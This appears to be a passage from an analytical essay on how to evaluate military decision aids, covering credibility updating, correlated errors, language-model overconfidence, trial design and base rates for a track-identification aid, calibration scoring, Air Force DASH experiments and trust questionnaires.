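That error matters when the commander has to decide whether to keep working on the problem. Miller and colleagues point out that the updated credibility can be used to calculate the value of a perfectly credible model, which is the most that any further modelling could be worth. After the update, there is about a 6% chance that attacking is really worth less than holding. Discovering this in time would help, but the gain averaged over all the possibilities is only about 0.2 points. With the error, the same calculation gives a 22%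 chance and a gain of 2.2 points, roughly ten times too much. If the commander would lose one point by spending another day on analysis while the enemy dug in, it would be better to act now, but the mistaken figure would lead the commander to wait.

Before the commander used the aid, a perfectly credible model would have had an expected value of about 4 points, and this aid about 3.2. Those figures depend heavily on how close the options look at the start. *The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis* treats modelling as a way of obtaining information and shows that, under certain conditions, its expected value is greatest when the options look equally good beforehand. If the commander had intuitively valued attacking at 50, the same as holding, a perfectly credible model would have been worth about 8 points. If the commander had valued attacking at 10, the model would have been worth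 about 0.2, because almost no result from it would change the decision.

An evaluator who is buying an aid cares about all the decisions it will serve. Miller and colleagues suggested drawing a single tree for a whole family of similar decisions. They call it a stochastic decision tree because its probabilities and values have a joint probability distribution of their own. They expected that data alone would rarely supply this distribution, so analysts would generate it from models of likely scenarios. The analyst can then look for an algebraic expression for the aid's value or, if that is too hard, have a computer draw many sets of probabilities and values at random and calculate what the aid's information would be worth in each.

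Suppose a commander intuitively rates attacking equal to holding in half of the decisions and 40 points below it in the other half, with the same standard deviations as before. The aid would be worth about 7 points in each close decision and 0.1 in each of the others, or 3.6 on average. A trial of only close decisions would overstate its average value about twofold.

### Lopsided errors and wide disagreements

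The formula assumes that errors roughly follow a bell curve, but military plans can fail in ways that do not fit one. If there is a 5% chance that the tree omits an ambush that would make the attack worth −200, the expected value of attacking drops from 64 to about 51, barely better than holding. A commander who entered only a central estimate and a symmetrical range would not see this drop.

Another drawback of the bell curve is that the updated credibility is the same however far apart the two estimates are. In the example they differ by 30, which is unremarkable given their standard deviations. If the aid had valued the attack at 140, the formula would give 120 with the same credibility as before. With a gap that large, the commander should suspect that one of the ranges is wrong or that the tree contains a mistake, and check for both before averaging the estimates.

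### Bias in the winning option

Miller and colleagues also assume that a commander with no prior view of the decision would adopt the model's answer unchanged. This assumption is reasonable only if the model has no systematic bias. They think a good aid would remove such biases by helping the user structure the problem.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, identified a bias that good structure does not remove. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. In one of their examples, which the lecture notes *Optimizer's Curse* (2020) reproduce, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average about 0.85 too high. With 30 options, it is about 2 too high, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the planning aid's 70 is the best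 score among 30 equally good variants of the attack, and each score has a standard deviation of 10, the commander should expect the true value to be nearer 50.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates as noisy and mixing them with prior estimates, as the 1980 formula already does. This works only if the prior is sensible and the commander applies it to every option. A commander who has no view, and so adopts the aid's figures unchanged, gets no protection.

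### Errors that the commander and the aid share

The most doubtful assumption is that the model's errors are independent of the commander's. The commander supplies the tree's probabilities, so a commander who intuitively underestimates the enemy will probably do so in the tree as well. Miller and colleagues recognized this and restricted their result to fairly extensive modelling that takes the commander's thinking well beyond where it began. They warned that a simple model built in a short crisis would depend heavily on intuition, and left this dependence to later research.

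The best weights for two unbiased estimates depend partly on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine* that the less precise estimate should get no weight when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. In the example that ratio is 10/20, so at a correlation of 0.5 the best weight on the commander's intuition is zero and the best estimate is the aid's 70.

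*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a pool of equally informative clues, some known to the human, some to the AI and some to both. An aid with four times the commander's precision has four times as many clues. If the aid has all of the commander's clues, the correlation between their errors is exactly 0.5. The commander's view then deserves no weight because the aid has already used all the information behind it.

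Ignoring the correlation would not change the decision here, since 64 and 70 both favour attacking. The estimate of 64 is also nearly as accurate, with a true standard deviation of 10.6, compared with 10 for the estimate of 70. But the commander would believe the standard deviation was about 9, and so would be more confident in the estimate than the evidence justifies.

Overlap does more harm when the aid is less accurate than the commander. Suppose the figures are reversed, so that the commander's standard deviation is 10 and the aid's is 20, and the aid has no information that the commander lacks. If the commander treats the aid's answer as independent, the commander's standard deviation rises to 10.6, while the commander again believes it has fallen to 9. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They show that when overlap is moderate, a weak AI can make a person's decisions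 worse even though it provides some new information, and that it is better to withhold the AI until it improves.

At correlations above 0.5, the best weight on the commander's intuition in the original example becomes negative. At 0.8 it is minus one third, and the best estimate is 80. This is higher than either the commander's or the aid's estimate because both have probably erred in the same direction, and the less precise one has probably erred further. Radchenko and colleagues found that weights in this region are unstable, because a small mistake about the correlation can change them greatly. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, and a commander who can only guess at the correlation would be wise to do the same.

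Others had found the same difficulty with Morris's rule for experts. In 1981, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* extended the bell-curve case to dependent sources and found the combined distribution quite sensitive to the dependence. *Combining Overlapping Information* later examined experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. The sharpest criticism came in 1986, in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*. Morris's rule was meant to spare the decision-maker from working out how likely each expert opinion would be under each possible truth. According to the 1986 paper, the decision-maker has to calibrate the expert first, and doing that properly means working out those same probabilities.

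### The objection that intangibles resist numbers

Some critics reject formal decision analysis altogether. Miller and colleagues discuss objections from Tribe, Dreyfus and Dreyfus, and Hoos, who held that the most important parts of a decision are often those nobody can quantify, and that formal analysis tends to leave them out. The objection is strongest for experienced people who decide well but cannot explain how. The organisation theorist March called this adaptive rationality.

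Miller and colleagues concede that some people are naturally good decision-makers and that no logic guarantees that an aid will beat intuition every time. They also concede that the critics would be right if the commander had to accept or reject the aid's answer as a whole. They reply that the commander can enter an intuition into the formula as an estimate, without breaking it into parts. For example, a commander who distrusts an ally for reasons that are hard to put into words can value the joint attack at 40.

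This answers the complaint that analysis leaves out intangibles, but the commander must still express them as a value and a range. The range is the weak point because people are usually overconfident, so many commanders will give ranges that are too narrow and the formula will overweight their intuition. If the commander in the example had claimed a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, the updated value would have been 46 and the decision would have been to hold. The range is at least on record, so a chief of staff can ask the commander to justify it.

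### Aids built on language models

Miller and colleagues thought their method could extend to other aids of known structure with a finite number of inputs. A large language model that drafts courses of action does not fit that description in any useful way. It contains billions of learned numbers, none of which is "the probability that the bridge will hold", so the commander has nothing to put ranges around in step 3 and cannot begin step 4.

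To get around this, the language model can draft a decision tree and the commander can then supply the ranges. The tree becomes the aid, and the 1980 method applies to it much as it would to a tree a staff officer drew. The commander still has to judge whether the draft leaves out an important branch.

The other way is to ask the language model for its own range and use that as cm, but the evidence is against taking such ranges at face value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models rough estimation questions and found that ranges meant to contain the true answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics such as disease rates and labour-market figures. Their 95% ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, and longer reasoning did not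 consistently improve their accuracy. Choosing a campaign plan is a hard task, and Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest.

Errors of this size can reverse the decision in the example. If the aid's errors follow a bell curve and it is as overconfident as the average in the study by Epstein and colleagues, a stated standard deviation of 10 is really about 28. The updated value is then just over 50, so the two options are about equally good. If the aid is as overconfident as the best-performing model in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, the true standard deviation is about 34, the updated value is 48, and holding is better.

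Both studies corrected the overconfidence with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges need to be. An evaluator could correct the planning aid's ranges for travel times this way, using hundreds of past convoy journeys. But there is no similar set of past cases for the value of attacking this enemy in this place, and a correction based on convoy journeys may not apply to it.

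Overlap between the aid's evidence and the commander's is also harder to judge when the aid is a language model. A commander can see which of their own guesses went into a decision tree, but cannot see whether a language model learned from the same doctrine manuals, campaign histories and news reports that shaped their own view. An example from Amin and colleagues shows how much overlap can reduce the value of a second opinion. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A person flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the person on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83%, but if the AI only repeats the doctor's evidence, it stays at 6.5%.

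Amin and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, the share of their information that a given expert already has stays roughly constant, as long as the models draw on the same pool of sources. Access to a new source, such as a sensor feed that the commander has not seen, can lower that share.

People do not seem to make these adjustments unaided. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its recommendations.) On average, participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they held with near certainty. Bayes' theorem implies that they should have changed them less in that case than when they were undecided. The pattern was the same whether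 or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was.

Kovach and colleagues also describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight and ignored its dependence on their own information. These two mistakes partly cancel when a weak aid mostly repeats what the user knows, since its advice should get little weight anyway. They reinforce each other when a strong aid already includes the user's information, as in the attack example at a correlation of 0.5. There the aid should get all the weight, but ignoring the overlap cuts its share to 80%, and underweighting cuts it further.

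Step 1 of the 1980 procedure offers some protection, because the commander records an intuitive value before seeing the aid's answer. It protects less if the staff have spent the week summarising intelligence reports with the same language model, because the commander's intuition will already reflect some of the model's errors.

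## Testing an aid that makes the same kind of judgment many times

The 1980 formula depends on the commander's own opinion of how far off an estimate might be. Testers can replace that opinion with a count of the track aid's mistakes in a trial. The count is useful to an officer on watch only if the aircraft in the trial resembled the ones the officer faces.

### Running the trial

The testers begin by writing down exactly what the aid has to do. "Label hostile aircraft" is too vague, so they have to decide whether an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft counts as hostile, how soon the aid must label a new track, and how to score tracks that it leaves unlabeled. An aid could reach 93% by waiting until every aircraft is almost overhead, when the label is of little use. The testers also list the conditions that could affect the result, such as weather and the density of air traffic.

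Testers then choose the tracks. Those recorded at random on real patrols are the most representative, but few of them are hostile. If 2% are, 1,000 tracks include only about 20 hostile aircraft, and an aid that flags 19 of them could plausibly have a true hit rate between 76% and 99%. Testers can add hostile tracks, for example by having friendly pilots play the enemy, until they have several hundred. This does not distort the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, because each is calculated from only one kind of aircraft, hostile or not, but the pilots must fly as real attackers would. The developers must not have trained the aid on any of the test tracks, or it may do well on them and badly on new ones.

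To score the aid, the testers compare each label with what the aircraft really was, which they need to establish from independent evidence such as flight plans or the pilots' own logs. The watch officer's judgment is a poor substitute because the officer is right only 80% of the time. An aid that is right 93% of the time, with errors unrelated to the officer's, would agree with the officer on only 76% of tracks, while an aid that copied all of the officer's judgments, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

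Overall accuracy is also a poor summary. Where 2% of aircraft are hostile, a broken aid that labels every aircraft harmless is right 98% of the time, more often than the track aid. The testers should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and for each condition. If 900 of 1,000 test tracks come from the open ocean, where the aid gets 93% right, and 100 come from the strait, where it gets 75% right, the combined figure is 91%, and a captain bound for the strait could not tell from it that the aid does worse there.

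After any change to the aid, the testers repeat the trial with the old tracks and some new ones, because developers who have studied the old results tend to fix those particular cases.

### The chance that a label is right

Statisticians call the share of "hostile" labels that are right the label's positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate as well as on the aid:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

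Suppose 2% of 10,000 tracks are hostile. The aid flags 186 of the 200 hostile tracks and 686 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only 21% of its 872 warnings are true. If half the tracks were hostile and the aid's error rates stayed the same, 93% of its warnings would be true.

| Base rate | "Hostile" labels that are right | "Not hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 7% | 50% | 0.6% |
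| 20% | 77% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 93% | 7% |

The aid labels 93% of all tracks correctly in every row. An evaluator would help the officer more by providing a table like this one than by reporting only that number, because the base rate can change within hours when a raid is expected.

The formula also shows which improvements would raise the predictive value most. At a base rate of 2%, a perfect hit rate would raise it only from 21% to 23%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 35%, and reaching 90% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 7% to about 0.2%. Requiring stronger evidence before the aid flags an aircraft would achieve part of that cut, but the aid would then miss more attackers. If a second aid with the same error rates also flagged the aircraft, and its errors were independent of the first aid's, the chance that the aircraft is an attacker would rise from 21% to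 78%, whereas running the first aid again on the same data would not change it.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Some failures matter even if they are rare. Suppose the navy wants 95% confidence that the aid labels as hostile fewer than 1% of airliners that are broadcasting their identity correctly. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of no errors in n independent trials would be 0.99 to the power n. That chance first falls below 5% at 299 trials, so the navy needs 299 trials without an error. Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence level, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials.

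An aid that makes even one error in the 299 trials fails the test. Testers who want to allow one error need 473 trials and must choose that number in advance. If a company can rerun the 299-trial test with fresh airliners whenever its aid fails, an aid with a true error rate of 1% has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Even a good aid, with a true error rate of 0.1%, fails the test about a quarter of the time.

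The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Flights by 299 airliners on the same route on the same clear morning are closer to one trial repeated than to 299 separate ones. Testing for missed attackers takes even longer, because at a base rate of 2% a tester needs about 15,000 tracks to find 299 hostile aircraft.

### What a trial can miss

Even a large trial can leave out the difficult cases. Testers often have to drop tracks that nobody could identify afterwards, and many of those were probably hard for the aid too. If they drop a tenth of the tracks, and the aid gets 93% of the others right but only 60% of the dropped ones, its true accuracy is about 90%.

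An enemy who adapts is a more serious problem. Suppose that 90% of the hostile aircraft in the trial flew straight at the ship and the rest followed an airliner route. The aid flagged 99% of the first group and 40% of the second, for an overall hit rate of 93%. If the enemy discovers this weakness and sends every attacker along the airliner route, the hit rate drops to 40%, and the aid misses 120 of 200 attackers instead of 14. Random sampling does not protect against this, because the enemy does not choose routes at random. The testers can have a team play the enemy and search for the conditions in which the aid performs worst, then report the hit rate in those conditions alongside the average.

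An enemy can also feed the aid false data, for example by broadcasting an airliner's identity code or creating tracks of aircraft that do not exist. Recordings from quiet patrols are unlikely to contain either.

In war, a crew may never learn whether an aircraft was hostile. A hostile aircraft that the aid has cleared may take its photographs and leave, and the ship's log will show a correct clearance. If all 14 missed aircraft did this, the aid's recorded hit rate would be 100%. When a crew shoots down a flagged aircraft over deep water, they may record it as hostile only because the aid flagged it, and that record would then be counted as evidence that the aid was right. Investigating a random sample of both cleared and flagged aircraft would reduce the problem, but a navy at war may not be able to spare the people.

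### Aids that state a probability

An aid that states the probability that each aircraft is hostile gives the officer more information than one that gives only a label, provided that the probabilities are calibrated. This means, for example, that about 80% of the aircraft given an 80% probability turn out to be hostile. Testers check calibration by grouping the tracks by stated probability and comparing each group's average probability with the share that were hostile. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

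The Brier score measures the error in the aid's stated probabilities, and a perfect score is zero. For each track, the tester counts a hostile aircraft as 1 and a harmless one as 0, subtracts that number from the stated probability that the aircraft is hostile, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all tracks.

| Track | Stated probability of hostile | Truth | Squared error |
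|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Hostile (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | Hostile (1) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | Harmless (0) | 0.49 |
| D | 0.2 | Harmless (0) | 0.04 |
| E | 0.1 | Harmless (0) | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.118 |

Most of the score comes from track C. If the aid had given that aircraft a probability of 0.99, the score would have risen to 0.216, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 0.5 every time.

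Squaring also removes any reward for exaggeration. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, the lowest possible, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30.

An aid can have a low Brier score and still be useless. If 2% of aircraft are hostile, an aid that gives every aircraft a 2% probability of being hostile is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.02, but it cannot distinguish hostile aircraft from harmless ones. Testers should therefore compare an aid's Brier score with the score from always giving the base rate, and should also measure how well the aid ranks cases. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hostile aircraft gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

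### The stated confidence of language models

A language model will state a confidence if asked, and in 2026 several groups tested whether those figures can be trusted. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model listed 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, gave each a probability, and then attempted them all. The researchers excluded 13 that had already been solved or had faulty wording. The model's probabilities for the other 87 implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved 9.

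| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 from answering 10%. Yet the AUROC was 0.71, so the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it would solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above and 5 of the other 70. A staff could reasonably use ratings like these to decide which of many drafts to read first, but not to decide how much to trust any one of them.

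Some of this overconfidence came from the design. The model kept only problems it rated highly, so the optimizer's curse applies, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often gave a high probability when it had a plausible first step but no complete proof.

The gap is smaller on ordinary questions. Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across 11 models from 2025 and earlier. One of their tests asked for a person's age at death, given sex and current age, and for the chance that the guess would fall within a set number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated chance was 34%, while the true chance was about 10%. But over the whole test, the five reasoning models had an expected calibration error of only about 4 percentage points, compared with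 15 for the six chat models. The number of years in each question indicates how hard it is, since one year is a narrower target than twenty, but a campaign plan gives no similar indication of how hard it is to judge.

A more accurate model can also be less well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. The best Brier score was 0.103, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than calibrated guessing would have. An evaluator who picks a model for its accuracy therefore has to test its calibration separately. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so the 0.103 does not show that these models are better calibrated than the one in the mathematics study.

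In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers. A commander who double-checked only the answers with a stated confidence below 80 would have missed most of the errors. This does not by itself prove that the models were miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated aid that states 90% confidence for every answer is wrong a tenth of the time, and all its wrong answers carry that same 90%.

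A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when a user supplied them and up to 60% when the answers were their own. An evaluator who wants a planning aid to rate its own plan could present the plan as a staff officer's and check whether the ratings then predict the experts' verdicts better.

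### Machine-made plans against human ones

Testers can assess a planning aid by giving it many invented problems and having experts judge its answers, since nobody can count its mistakes over years of real campaigns. The US Air Force has used this method in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

For DASH-2, in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers spent two weeks writing tools that choose a weapon for a given target. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the tools made recommendations 16 times faster than people, with similar error rates (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude said the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force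 AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. The two officers probably measured different things, so testers need to define the task before they time it. The Air Force's own article is titled *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, but its text describes the software as about as accurate as people.

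Some of the DASH-2 plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Ohlund said about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 bad ones, far more than a staff could check in that time. He added that one correction to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90%, but confirming this would require making the correction and repeating the test.

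DASH-3, held in the autumn of 2025, produced the most favourable result. Teams planned airstrikes, moved aircraft from damaged bases and protected a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human ones. The tools took under a minute, while people took about 19.

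That comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. If seven equally good tools, each with a true rate of 85%, had made 20 plans apiece, luck would have raised the top score to about 95%. Such luck can't explain the gap from 48%, but the test conditions may explain much of it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately put the participants in a situation outside their normal training. The participants also used unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all of that material for its software beforehand. Claude's example of a subtle error involved weather, which entered DASH-3 only when staff announced effects such as a closed airfield. Ohlund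 said none of the tools was ready for operations.

A judgment that a plan is viable also does not show that it is the best plan or that it would beat an enemy. The result is good evidence that software can quickly assemble workable plans from a tidy set of facts, but weak evidence of how it would handle the contradictory reports that a real headquarters receives.

Later experiments have added little evidence about accuracy. In May 2026, the Air Force chained tools from different companies, so that one identified objects, the next matched weapons to them and a third drafted plans. Participants reported large savings in time, but the analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Chaining makes accuracy more important, because if three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only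 73% of the time. Another DASH experiment had a sound design, comparing runs with and without the tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for it.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses documents closer to those a headquarters deals with. It tests mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents, and wrote a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail checks. The best of twenty models passed 62% of the checks. In the main comparison, models passed 58% of the checks whose answer was in a single document and 33% of those that required a judgment the documents did not state. About 60% of the failures were omissions. Each analysis also contained three to five of the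 mistakes that the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A commander reading such an analysis would have trouble noticing what was missing, because what is on the page is mostly sound.

The study has no human score to compare with the 62%, and three of its four authors work for Scale AI, an AI vendor. It also shows that the ground truth for planning is uncertain. When four trained planners graded the same 190 items, their agreement was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they split two against two on 26 items.

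Two smaller studies did include people. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared a staff of 14 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College, who took about five hours, with two students using AI, who took two hours. Weist and Kepley rated the AI-assisted briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that needed maps and diagrams. Because they defined the human product as 100%, the AI could get no credit for the parts they thought it did better, such as the mission statement. They also ran only one trial.

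Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, had six officers and three models from 2025 analyse ten real battles with names, dates and places removed. Coders checked the answers against about 30 historical facts per battle. On a combined measure of correctness and coverage, the best officer scored 0.893 and the best model 0.874. The researchers did not test whether this small difference was statistically significant. Every participant named the right winner in every battle, so that question could not distinguish good judgment from bad.

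A range of human plans for the same problem would be a better standard. Sarjakivi and Moilanen had such a range for *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, because 17 teams in NATO's Locked Shields 2025 exercise received the same scenario and orders. With that many plans, an evaluator can check whether a machine's plan falls within the range of expert opinion instead of treating one staff's answer as correct.

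Some parts of a planning aid's work, such as travel times, fuel needs and distances, have right answers, so testers can build a track record by scoring the aid on thousands of them. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that experiments at the US Army War College found language models unreliable at calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. A bad score would be reason enough to reject the aid, even though these tests cannot show that its plans are wise.

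### Indices based on stable explanations

Where nobody knows the right answer, evaluators may measure some other property of the aid and call it credibility. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) proposes a Credibility Index via Explanation Stability for models used in business, such as those that predict which customers will leave. In that paper, credibility means that the reasons behind a prediction stay the same when the data change slightly, which is narrower than having reason to believe the prediction.

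The calculation starts with an explanation method that gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. The tester adds small random errors to the inputs, recalculates the contributions, and repeats this many times. The changes are then averaged, with weights of 1 for the most important input, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the one after that, and so on:

index = max(0, 1 − average weighted change / weighted size of the original contributions)

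Suppose the track aid labels an aircraft hostile, with contributions of 0.4 from speed, 0.2 from heading and 0.1 from altitude. In every noisy run, these contributions become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The weighted change is 0.133 and the weighted size is 0.533, so the index is 0.75, compared with 1 if the contributions had not changed.

The formula does not include the aircraft's true identity. A crude aid that labels every aircraft faster than 400 knots hostile would flag an airliner at 480 knots because of its speed, and would do so again if the speed reading were off by a few knots. Its explanation would never change, so it would score 1 while mislabeling every airliner at cruising speed. Conversely, if two sensors carry the same information, small errors may shift the credit from one to the other and lower the index, even though the label is right every time.

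Văduva and colleagues tested the index on three business datasets and found that it separated models better than an equally weighted version. That supports their choice of weights but does not show that predictions with high scores are more often right. The index is still useful as a warning. If an error smaller than the radar's normal error changes the main reason for a label, the officer should not rely on that reason when deciding whether to fire.

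Testers know which of the track aid's labels were wrong, so they could check whether a low index also indicates a wrong label. They would calculate the index for each track and see whether the mislabeled tracks tended to have a lower one. They have no list of wrong answers for the planning aid, so a high index would show only that the aid gives the same reasons each time.

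## Measuring how far a commander trusts and follows an aid

A navy can learn from a trial how often the track aid is right. It must also find out whether its officers believe the aid and whether they follow the labels they should. Evaluators can ask officers what they think of the aid or record how they act on its labels. What officers say is often a poor guide to what they do, and officers who frequently follow the aid may still follow the wrong labels.

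### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire came out of research for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, objected that earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory of trust, so they based theirs on the words people associate with trust. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped choose the words, and 120 people rated 96 of them by how closely they related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people, ten of whom were asked to think of automated systems, then rated the similarity of 435 pairs of words. The researchers used a computer to group the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each of 12 groups.

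Users rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Participants in the original research did not judge a real machine, and the researchers had tested only the words, not the finished statements. They called the scale a proposal and suggested validating it by making a system worse and checking whether people both rate it lower and use it less.

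Later researchers have confirmed that people rate worse systems lower. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation study by Australian researchers, 270 people read short descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. They trusted the good versions much more, scoring them 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations, and a statistical model that included them explained more than 70% of the variation in those intentions. But nobody used the systems, and people reported their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, which tends to make the answers agree.

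How to combine the answers is less settled. Evaluators usually reverse the five distrust ratings and combine all 12 ratings into one score, because the original research found that trust and distrust, as words, were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. But in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 questionnaires from US Army experiments in which people searched for targets with an autonomous agent, and found that the answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust.

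Officers with very different views of an aid can get nearly the same score when trust and distrust are combined. Suppose one officer gives every trust statement a 6 and every distrust statement a 5, because the aid works well but the officer stays on guard. Another gives every trust statement a 3 and every distrust statement a 1, because the aid seems neither impressive nor suspicious. Their combined scores are 4.75 and 4.67. Reporting trust and distrust separately shows the difference, although the gap between the two measures may partly reflect how people answer positively and negatively worded questions.

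Wright and colleagues also found that the last statement, "I am familiar with the system", fitted poorly with the others, which is unsurprising because an officer can be very familiar with a bad aid. They discarded 101 of 604 questionnaires, for reasons that included giving the same answer to all 12 statements.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, built a shorter questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Its nine statements avoid words such as "deceptive", which describe people better than machines. Four statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested it on military-affiliated and civilian samples and found that the answers fell into these two groups and predicted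 scores on related measures. The division helps a tester spot possible over-trust, for example in an officer in the strait who rates the aid's performance highly but admits to not understanding its limitations.

Researchers are still adding questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* includes a three-item version of the Air Force scale, short enough to repeat during a task. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents the PT-LLM-8, an instrument for large language models. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, describes a questionnaire for test engineers, with questions written for the particular machine and task. People found the tailored questions easier to interpret, but these are pilot results, and some participants seem to have copied and pasted their answers.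 *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that tailoring a validated survey by changing parts of it can easily invalidate it.

These scores don't show whether trust is calibrated, because a rating of 5.5 out of 7 can't be compared with an accuracy of 75%. An evaluator can get closer by asking the officer to predict something checkable, such as how many of the aid's next 100 labels in this strait will be right. An officer who thinks the aid is about as accurate as a coin toss might say 50. The evaluator should also ask how many of the 100 the officer would expect to get right without the aid.

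### What people say and what they do

TOAST's developers tested whether its scores predict behaviour. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) had 294 people sort pictures of bullets and empty casings online, with an automated helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. People first decided whether to use the helper on each item. Then they decided for blocks of four items, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for mistakes.

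Trust scores fell among people who had used the 60% helper item by item and did not change significantly among those with the 90% helper, so the questionnaire was sensitive to poor performance. But the final scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with reliance, which the researchers measured by how sharply each person turned to manual sorting as the penalty rose.

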